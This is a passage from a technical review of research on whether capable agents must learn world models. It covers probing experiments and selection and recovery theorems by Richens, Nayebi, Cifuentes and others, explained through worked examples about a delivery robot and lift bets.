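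After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the second probe predicted the first five moves better before the reasoning than after it, though it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. One interpretation is that the model discards the wider map as it chooses its next move.

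Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes fitted its internal map. On average, 58% of its bad moves would have been among the best moves if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that some failures came from an incorrect map rather than from lack of a goal. But there are only four possible moves, and several may be equally good, so some matches would occur by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid about 87% of the time and the decoded one 82.5% of the time, so the probe must have missed information that the model used.

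The poorly represented walls are an exception to the pattern of gaps that training or the task doesn't penalize. In the most maze-like grids, the model needed information about where the walls were, and only 67% of its moves were optimal.

The researchers mostly failed to change the model's moves by intervening on its activations. Changing activations at a single layer, in the places where the probes had found the map, had no effect. Moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product. The model had access to the grid's text throughout, so like Brooks's robots it could look again instead of relying on a stored map.

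## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices, 2021 to 2025

To use a probe, researchers need access to a network's activations and some idea of what to look for. A probe also shows only what one network has learned, not whether other successful agents would have to learn the same thing. Some researchers instead start from an agent's choices and try to prove what any agent that chooses well enough must know.

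### Selection theorems as a programme

Wentworth set out this research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). Evolution, the training of a neural network and competition between firms all keep some designs and discard others. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent such a process will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted to know what parts these agents have (such as goals and world models), how the parts interact, and how they correspond to the physical system. He suggested looking for clues in biology. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he asked whether this could become a general theorem about agents.

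According to the coherence theorems, the best-known results of this kind, an agent bets as if it assigns probabilities and utilities to the outcomes and maximises expected utility, unless some other strategy is clearly better. Wentworth thought that the theorems' assumptions and their picture of an agent did not quite fit real agents. In a review posted under the essay, DragonGod supported the programme but pointed out that the theorems assume that preferences never change and cover every pair of options. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text does not fit the traditional idea of one.

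### Too many situations to memorise

Thane Ruthenis's *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* starts with an agent that stores a list of situations with a good response to each, and uses the response for the most similar situation on the list. This fails when the environment is too varied for the agent's memory.

If the delivery robot's building has 20 doors, each either open or locked, there are more than a million combinations. If the robot stores routes for 1,000 of them, and each route still works when any one door changes, those routes cover at most 1,000 × 21 = 21,000 combinations, or about 2%. For the rest, the robot has to work out which doors are locked and derive a route from that.

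Ruthenis concludes that such environments put pressure on an agent to model its surroundings, but not that the agent must search through possible actions. It might go straight from a description of the situation to an action, as a calculator goes from a sum to its answer. The argument leaves out agents like Brooks's robots, which had neither a long list nor a model. A short rule such as "if a door is locked, try the next one" could work for many of the million combinations.

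In a second essay, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis argues that distant rewards require models that cover more of the world. If the robot drops a parcel down a chute and a porter later wheels it to the mail room, the result depends on the chute, the trolley and the porter's rounds. A learner doesn't know at first which features of the world affect its reward, so Ruthenis expects it to learn as many regularities as it can. But Ruthenis also explains that a learner might stop early if it finds something that usually accompanies the reward before it finds the real source, because it would then have little reason to keep looking. Vakalis's experiments also suggest that training can miss a regularity when the gain from learning it is small.

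### Adapting to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved the first of these theorems to recover a detailed model of the world. They showed that an agent that copes with enough changes to how its environment works must have learned what causes what. A barometer's needle, for example, drops before rain but does not cause it. A robot that had learned only the correlation would pack a waterproof cover whenever the needle was low, even after someone told it that the needle was stuck.

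A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. It lets us predict the effect of an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take a particular value. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that learns how its environment has changed and then makes a single decision. If it makes the best possible decision after every change in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out the causal model of everything that affects its utility.

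Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The robot scores 1 point if it packs the cover on a rainy day or leaves it behind on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. We tell the robot that someone will leave tomorrow's weather alone with probability q and otherwise make it rain. The probability of rain is then

0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The robot should pack the cover if this is more than one half, so it changes its decision when q passes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. An observer who didn't know how often it rains could find this point by trying different values of q, then use it to calculate the 30% chance of rain. To find out whether air pressure affects rain, the observer repeats the procedure with the pressure forced low and then forced high. Pressure affects rain if the implied chance of rain differs between the two. The full proof works back from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.

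The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must perform well under changes to every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and under random mixtures of these changes. The variables must include every common cause of the others, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent's decision must also not affect the relevant parts of the environment. This last condition holds for forecasting and diagnosis but not for a robot moving around a building, though Richens and Everitt expect their proofs could be extended to such cases.

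Even then, the result covers only "almost all" environments. It can fail in finely balanced ones, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. Changes to this variable would never affect the best decision, so the variable could not be inferred from the decisions.

The choices of an agent that falls slightly short of the best utility still determine an approximate causal model. When this shortfall, called regret, is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

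*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents learn about changes through their senses, whereas the paper's agent is given a description of each change. In a comment, one of the paper's authors agreed that this was unnatural, but replied that adapting without the description is harder, so an agent that could do so would also need a causal model. The reply is correct, but it narrows the range of agents to which the theorem applies. For example, a robot that can't see the sky can't adapt to a change in the weather unless someone tells it about the change.

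### One environment and many goals

Richens and colleagues next kept the environment the same and varied the goals. They wanted to infer a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour and goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state in full. The agent can reach every state from every other state. It has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

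A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several simple goals in sequence, and can include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could have the goal of either repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

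The agent is goal-conditioned and never chooses at random, but it can be imperfect. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices are enough to calculate an estimate P̂ with

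|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error bound shrinks as the goals get longer or the agent gets more reliable. The same calculation works for every combination of state, action and next state, so the estimates together form a world model in the strict sense.

### How the bets reveal a probability

The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot from the lobby to the fourth floor on 30% of rides and to the second floor on the rest. The robot is good at achieving its goals, but we don't know how the lift behaves. We choose a number k and offer the robot a goal with two alternatives:

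- turn left now, then ride the lift from the lobby ten times and reach the fourth floor at most k times
- turn right now, then ride the lift from the lobby ten times and reach the fourth floor more than k times.

The first turn commits the robot to one of the bets and has no effect on the lift. After that, the robot can only keep returning to the lobby and riding again. Its chance of winning therefore depends on the same formula as the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. With N rides, the probability of reaching the fourth floor exactly r times is

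N! / (r! (N − r)!) × Pʳ (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ

Adding up these probabilities for ten rides with P = 0.3 gives the chance of winning each bet:

| k | At most k | More than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3. We only need its first turn for each k, so it never has to take the rides. Richens and colleagues estimate P by subtracting one half from this k and dividing by the number of rides, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. Nayebi later adapted this estimate to agents that sometimes choose at random.

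More rides give a more precise answer. Each ride adds two subgoals, pressing the button in the lobby and then arriving at the right floor (or a wrong one, if the bet calls for a miss). The first turn adds one more, so ten rides make a goal of depth 21.

| Rides | Depth, n | Robot switches at | Estimate | Limit on the error | Values of P with the same switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | k = 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
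| 100 | 201 | k = 30 | 0.295 | 0.046 | 0.296 to 0.306 |

The last column shows why more rides help. A robot would switch at 3 out of 10 for a fairly wide range of probabilities, but it would switch at 30 out of 100 only for a narrow range. Both estimates in the table are slightly low. Dividing k by the number of rides without subtracting one half gives exactly 0.3 in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove the general limit for this version.

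An unreliable robot can switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of one half, it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4 with ten rides, and from k = 28 to k = 32 with 100 rides, so the long bets still give P to within 0.02. According to the general limit, if an agent succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent, its goals would have to be about 100 times as deep to give P as precisely.

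The agent may know very little about rare events. If the lift goes to the basement on one ride in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that it won't go there in 100 rides. The robot should therefore bet on "at most k" for every k, as it would if the lift never went there. The best bets in the two cases stay the same until the number of rides reaches almost 700.

### Recovering a model from a trained agent

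Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount.

To recover the probabilities, they used a simpler set of bets. For the lift, they would ask the robot to choose between missing the fourth floor ten times in a row and reaching it k times in a row. Ten misses have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Two successes have a probability of 9% and three have a probability of 2.7%, so the robot switches at k = 3. The researchers then look for the value of P at which ten misses would be exactly as likely as 2.5 successes, halfway between the last two bets:

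P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰

This gives an estimate of about 0.28. These bets are easier to set up, though the guarantee on the error is weaker.

With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The error also fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues found that it fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 4%.

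At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal, so it guaranteed nothing about these agents, yet the method still worked. Good average performance was enough in practice, and Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem for that case.

Longer questions did little to reduce the error once the agent's own knowledge was the limit. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error was 0.157 at depth 50 and 0.155 at depth 600. This is because each agent chose its bets using a model it had built from its training data. The recovery method used only those choices, and it seems to have recovered the agent's model, mistakes included. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model has one.

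Richens and colleagues also point out that if an agent pursues its goals well according to its own view of the world, the same procedure recovers that view, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that wrongly believed the lift reached the fourth floor on half its rides would switch at five out of ten.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The limit on the error is uninformative for goals with a single subgoal. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about agents that care only about the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

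For an immediate goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose a robot at a fork turns left when its goal is to reach the charging point at the next step. We can conclude that turning left is at least as likely to work as turning right. But both turns might work every time, one time in a thousand, or never. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same outcome probabilities, so every choice is optimal whatever those probabilities are.

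A comparison between actions gives some information about the world, but it isn't a model that predicts what each action will do. The longer bets add a known standard of comparison, because the robot has to choose between "at most three" and "more than three", and the better choice depends on the actual probability.

An agent's choices under one long-term goal would not reveal its whole model either. In the 20-state environment, there are 5²⁰ rules that pick one of five actions in each state, so knowing which one the agent follows provides at most about 46 bits. That is too little to determine the environment's 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Recovering them all requires an agent that responds to many different goals.

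### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They argue that if a general agent has to learn an accurate model anyway, the difficulty of learning one is no longer a good reason to prefer model-free methods. They also infer that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning how its environment works.

This conclusion depends on what "model-free" means. The term usually describes a training method, and the theorem does not restrict how an agent learns. If Q-learning or any other method produced an agent good enough at the required goals, that agent's choices would determine the transition probabilities. A model-free method can therefore produce a general agent, provided the agent ends up with the information a model would contain.

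The agent also does not have to use this information as a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but do not prove that the agent plans with it or show what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense. The title of the conference proceedings version, *General agents need world models*, is easy to read as a claim about how agents think.

A robot could satisfy the conditions of the proof with two tables. For the 20-state environment and bets of ten tries, one table would list the 2,000 values of k at which to switch, and the other would list which action to take in each state to reach each other state. The robot would look up its answers without predicting anything. Yet the first table amounts to a list of rounded transition probabilities, which is the information in a world model, so an outsider could use it to predict the result of any action.

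The *Illustrated Summary* objects that the 2024 theorem describes only an agent's behaviour, whereas having a world model is a matter of the agent's internal structure. The objection applies equally to the later theorem. The coherence theorems have the same limitation, since an agent can bet as though it maximised a utility function without having one inside it. The recovered model also depends on the variables the researcher chooses. Someone could question the same doctor about salt intake and blood pressure, and then about diet and life expectancy, and recover two different causal models. The *Illustrated Summary* suggests that each model would show what the doctor's choices imply about its variables, and that neither need be the model in the doctor's head.

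Even so, these theorems establish more than the good regulator theorem or the proof that an observer can attribute beliefs to any successful regulator, because the recovered probabilities must be close to the real ones.

There is also an informal reason to expect an agent to have more than a set of tables. The proof uses only a small family of bets, but an agent that was good at every goal up to a given depth would need a far larger table. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No memory could hold an answer for each one, so the agent would have to work out its answers from something smaller. A predictive model is an obvious candidate, for much the same reason Ruthenis gave. This makes an internal model plausible but doesn't prove that the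 agent has one.

The family of goals is a more serious limit on what the theorem covers. Few agents need to ride a lift 100 times and predict how often it will reach the fourth floor. A robot might deliver parcels perfectly for years but be very bad at such predictions, and the theorem would then not apply to it. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave identifying them to later work. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

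The requirement that every state can be reached from every other also rules out permanent damage. If the robot could fall down the stairs and break, it could not return to the top for a second try, and the proof would no longer work. An agent has good reason to know about such dangers, but the theorem does not show that it must know about them.

An agent that satisfies the 2025 theorem may also know less about causes than one that satisfies the 2024 theorem. Suppose a warning light comes on at the same moment as the lift stops. The robot can plan a trip knowing only that the two happen together, but if someone removes the bulb, it needs to know whether the light comes on because the lift stops or the lift stops because the light comes on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

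They hope their method will help people check the plans of capable AI systems, since it works without access to a system's activations and recovers a more accurate model as the system becomes more capable. But it may miss some of what an agent knows, because an agent that knows its surroundings well but plans badly can make the wrong bets. The 20-state environment required estimates of 2,000 probabilities. A building with 20 doors that can each be open or closed has over a million states, even without counting the robot's position, so the method would need to be far more efficient to work there.

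## Which tasks force which distinctions, 2026

The 2025 theorem covers an agent that sees the full state, never chooses at random and does well at every goal up to a given depth. In 2026 several researchers relaxed these conditions, and their results link what an agent must know more closely to its tasks. An agent, however capable, can ignore a difference between two situations if that difference never changes the best choice in any of its tasks.

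### What a wrong bet costs

Nayebi starts with a single bet on which of two outcomes will happen. Suppose the likelier outcome has a probability of 0.8. An agent that always backs it wins 80% of the time, and an agent that always backs the other wins 20%. Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible success that an agent gives up, so the second agent's regret is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that makes the wrong bet one time in ten has a tenth of that regret, 0.075. In general,

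regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of making the worse bet. The margin m is the distance between the likelier outcome's probability and one half, which is 0.3 here.

Because w can take any value from 0 to 1, the formula covers agents that sometimes choose at random. It also shows that low regret reveals little when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. If the more likely outcome has a probability of 0.51, an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only 0.04.

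Nayebi applies the formula to the lift bets, in which a robot chooses between reaching the fourth floor at most k times in ten rides and reaching it more than k times. A robot that chooses at random may have no clear switching point, so Nayebi adds up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k. Suppose these are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for k = 0 to 4, and zero after that. Their sum is 3.1, so the estimate is (3.1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.26, compared with a true probability of 0.3.

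The robot's regret now has to be low only on average, over bets about every combination of state, action and next state. An agent can therefore qualify even if it fails completely at some goals, as the agents that Richens and colleagues trained did. But Nayebi's guarantee also covers only the average error, and an average error of 0.02 would allow one transition in 50 to be completely wrong. The guarantee is also loose, since for 100 rides and an average regret of 0.02 it limits the average error only to about 0.2. Nayebi notes that a sharper inequality would improve the figures.

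Even perfect bets cannot, in general, show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example of the following form. Suppose each of two lifts is prompt half the time. In one building, both lifts are always prompt or slow together. In another, one is prompt exactly when the other is slow. The best bets about each lift are the same in both buildings, but a robot that has just taken a slow lift would have gained by taking the other one in the second building but not in the first.

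### The price of aliasing

If the agent cannot see the state, a bet about a particular state no longer isolates one probability. Nayebi therefore uses tests like those in predictive state representations. Each test pairs a sequence of actions with a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall within the set, then carries out the actions. The bet does not affect the environment.

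At each of its two identical forks, the delivery robot must bet on whether it will see the mail room if it turns left and drives for two minutes. If people sometimes block the corridors or open a short cut, the probability of seeing it might be 0.8 from the north fork and 0.2 from the south fork. A robot that has forgotten the red door must bet "yes" with the same probability at both. If it always bets "yes", it makes the worse bet only at the south fork, and if it tosses a coin, it makes the worse bet half the time at each. Any other strategy also gives an average probability of one half. The worse bet has a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so the robot's average regret at the forks is 0.75/2 = 0.375.

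If 20% of the tested cases are like this, the robot's average regret over all cases is at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075, even if it makes every other bet perfectly. Nayebi's general bound is

average regret ≥ q × c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

A case consists of a test and two histories that end in the same observation. The number q is the share of cases in which the agent's memory is the same after both histories but opposite bets are right, each with a margin of at least γ.

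| Probability that the right bet wins | c | Least average regret if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The bound also implies that a robot whose average regret is below 0.075 confuses situations like the two forks in fewer than 20% of cases.

The bound depends on having some tests where "yes" is the right bet and others where "no" is. If "yes" were nearly always right, an agent could bet "yes" every time and remember nothing, much like the regulator that holds its outcome steady with one constant action.

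### Even bets and varying odds

Suppose now that turning left leads to the mail room with probability 0.9 at the north fork and 0.7 at the south fork. "Yes" is the best bet at both forks, so the robot can do as well as possible on this test without telling them apart.

More tests of the same kind do not always help. Nayebi proves this with an example that works like a status light, which turns green or red at the next step and then never changes. The probability of green is 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another. Every prediction about the light is certain to come true, certain to fail, or dependent on whether it turns green, and green is the best bet in both buildings. A robot could make the best bet on every test in both buildings, and an observer still could not tell which probability applied.

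Varying the odds solves this problem. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose it faces ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. At the north fork, a perfect robot prefers the event to the first nine lotteries, which gives an estimate of 9/10 = 0.9. At the south fork, it prefers the event to only the first seven. A robot that confused the forks would sometimes choose badly when the lottery's chance was 75% or 85%.

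For K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of the estimate is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With a single even lottery and no regret, this allows an error of 0.5, which is no better than knowing which outcome is more likely. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

This method recovers one prediction at a time. To recover the rule for how predictions change after each action and observation, Nayebi has to assume the rule is linear. The tester must also be able to question the agent after a suitable set of histories, which Nayebi suggests is practical mainly for limited tasks that can be restarted.

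### Separate skills and shared distinctions

Nayebi also derives results for tests that fall into separate blocks. For example, a robot might have 80% of its tests about corridors and 20% about lifts, with an average regret of 0.015 and a margin of 0.3. Harmful aliasing can then occur in at most 5% of the corridor cases and at most 20% of the lift cases. The limit is weaker for lifts because mistakes there add less to the overall average. As the regret approaches zero, harmful aliasing disappears from every block.

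Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but a single memory without separate parts for corridors and lifts would satisfy the proof, as long as it kept the distinctions that each block tests. The same reasoning applies when conditions change. If the lifts run only during the day, the same question has opposite answers by day and by night, so the robot's memory must track whether it is day or night. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which affect many decisions at once, but the theorem requires only that the robot keep the distinction.

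Another corollary gives conditions under which two agents must draw exactly the same distinctions. For each history, we record the answer to every test as "yes" if its probability is at least 0.5 + γ, "no" if it is at most 0.5 − γ, and "unsure" otherwise. Both agents must face the same tests and histories, and their regret must approach zero. Each agent must also be minimal, meaning that its memory is the same after any two histories with the same record. Whenever two histories have different records, some of the tests must call for opposite, confident bets. Under these conditions, the two agents' memories sort the tested histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

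The last condition rules out some ordinary cases, such as two histories that differ only because a test's answer is "yes" after one and "unsure" after the other, so the same bet suits both. Minimality is also an assumption about the agents, since low regret doesn't produce it. An agent that stored its whole history could have no regret, and its memory would contain the minimal agent's distinctions and many others. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents requires agents to make the same predictions. Nayebi's theorem requires them to face the same tests, so it does not show that agents with different goals will converge.

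### Blind agents and simpler goals

Cifuentes extended the 2025 theorem to agents that may choose at random. The agent must still do well at every goal, which here means succeeding more than half as often as the best possible agent. If half as often were enough, an agent could choose each bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also proved that the result holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. Suppose the robot's camera is broken and we offer it the lift bets. Its first turn commits it to one of the bets, and after that it can move at random. Because there is no time limit, it will eventually take the lift ten times. The first turn is therefore the only decision that matters, and choosing it well requires accurate probabilities for the lift.

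Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals referring to true states, which lets the robot achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations, and everything looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. A robot that had never had a working camera could not have learned the lift's probabilities from its own experience, so no ordinary learner would meet the theorem's conditions in such a building.

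In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav show that any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe. Their result assumes that a tester can reset the environment, recreate a history and question the agent again. Slightly inexact resets add only a small error.

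Cifuentes also simplified the goals. With ten rides, the original pair of bets covers all 1,024 possible orders of hits and misses. Cifuentes needs only two fixed sequences, such as ten misses in a row or three hits in a row. Richens and colleagues had used such sequences in their experiment. If the agent never chooses at random and its failure rate is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the length of the sequences. The general limit for the original bets shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

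However, long sequences are extremely unlikely. If the lift misses the fourth floor on 70% of rides, the probability of 100 misses in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. No agent could learn to choose between goals like this by attempting them. It would have to work out the answer from what it had learned on shorter trips, and that it can do so is a further assumption. By contrast, one of the original bets always wins at least half the time.

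### Models that are accurate only in parts

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an agent falls short of the best possible agent at any goal, its failure rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% on long enough goals. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at collecting a parcel 90% as often as the best possible agent. It will succeed at collecting seven in a row, returning to the start each time, 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as often, and at collecting 50 in a row about 0.5% as often.

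The proof assumes that the agent reacts only to its current state and goal, and that it attempts each repetition exactly as it would the single goal. It does not require a complex environment, but it does require goals of unlimited length. It therefore does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which concerns how well the agent does up to a maximum depth fixed in advance.

Lu and colleagues conclude that we should examine an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For the lift, they would ask the robot to choose between reaching the fourth floor exactly r times in ten rides and reaching it exactly r + 1 times. If the true probability is 0.3, three is the most likely number of times, so a perfect robot prefers three to both two and four. From these choices, they would infer that the probability is between 3/11 and 4/11 and estimate it at the midpoint, 3.5/11, or about 0.32.

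For n rides and a failure rate of δ on these bets, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where P is the true probability and δ is below one half. With 100 rides, a failure rate of 1% and P = 0.3, the limit is 0.007, compared with 0.046 for the general theorem. More rides shrink only the first part. The second part remains unless the agent becomes more reliable.

The method works only if the tester already knows a transition's true probability, or has a good estimate of it, because a transition passes only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. A tester can therefore use it to audit an agent in a simulator or a well-measured building, but not to learn how an unknown building works. Lu and colleagues found smaller errors among the transitions that passed in a random environment with 20 states, which we should expect because the test selects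 for accuracy.

In a second experiment, a key and a door sat at maze transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper. The agents planned with an explicit model built from limited experience. The experiment therefore shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a known model, but not whether agents trained without an explicit model have such parts.

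When an agent performs badly, its behaviour is much weaker evidence about its model. A robot that never takes a working lift might believe the lift is broken, or it might plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which a poor agent's behaviour looks competent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also supports a limited conclusion, that agents able to achieve aims shared by many tasks must encode a partial predictive model suited to those tasks.

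### What the best policy for one reward reveals

Many agents are trained on a single reward function and never receive a separate goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much such an agent's policy reveals. Their environment has n states and m actions, and an observer initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. The agent sees the current state, has no memory and never chooses at random. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. If the observer learns which policy earns the most reward, this provides exactly

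n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward over time or the total over a fixed number of steps, with a minor extra condition if there is only one step.

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that choose one action for each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Exact ties have probability zero, so each policy is best in 1/mⁿ of environments, and learning the best policy narrows the possible environments to that share. With two states and two actions, there are four policies, so the observer gains 2 bits of information about the environment.

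With 20 states and five actions, an optimal policy therefore always reveals about 46 bits, the most any such policy could. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an observer would need optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards to gain an average of one bit about each probability. An agent that can handle the whole family of lift-style bets reveals far more, because each new bet compares the same probability with a different standard.

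The 46 bits specify only the best action in each state. A table of habits contains all of them, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent represents this information.

The assumption about environments also matters. In a randomly generated world, any action might lead anywhere and every choice affects the reward, but in a real building, a robot with a dead motor gets the same result from several commands. Harwood and colleagues allow the observer to consider some environments more likely than others, but only if swapping the names of the actions would make no difference. An observer who knows that "turn left" usually takes a robot left does not meet this condition, and may learn less from watching the robot turn left.

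### How far the tasks resemble real ones

The theorems that recover the most detailed models use the least natural tasks. In Nayebi's tests with hidden states, the agent places a bet and chooses no actions afterward. It is answering a question about the future, so doing well unsurprisingly requires accurate predictions. The proof adds how much error and randomness the conclusion can tolerate.

Some real tasks have this form. A language model that answers forecasting questions makes predictions directly. A delivery robot faces varying odds if it must choose between an unreliable lift and a staircase, because its chance of arriving on time by the stairs changes with the deadline. But Brooks's can-collecting robot had no comparable range of choices, so these results give no reason to expect a detailed model inside it.

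Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to ordinary work by using discounted rewards instead of bets. Suppose a robot works in two buildings that contain the same fork. The mail room is to the left in one building and to the right in the other, and nobody tells the robot which building it is in. It always reaches the fork after two steps, a wrong turn there loses 4 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. Yamin and colleagues prove that its memory at the fork must differ between the buildings if its value in each is less than

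½ × 0.9² × 4 = 1.62 points

below the best possible. If the shortfall is at most half a point, someone who could see only the robot's memory could identify the building at least 85% of the time, assuming that the two are equally likely.

This requires no artificial bets, but it shows only that the robot remembers which building it is in, not that it can predict where either corridor leads. To recover those predictions, Yamin and colleagues add "probe" goals whose values depend on what happens at the next step. They assume that the robot's memory contains enough information to estimate these values for every action.
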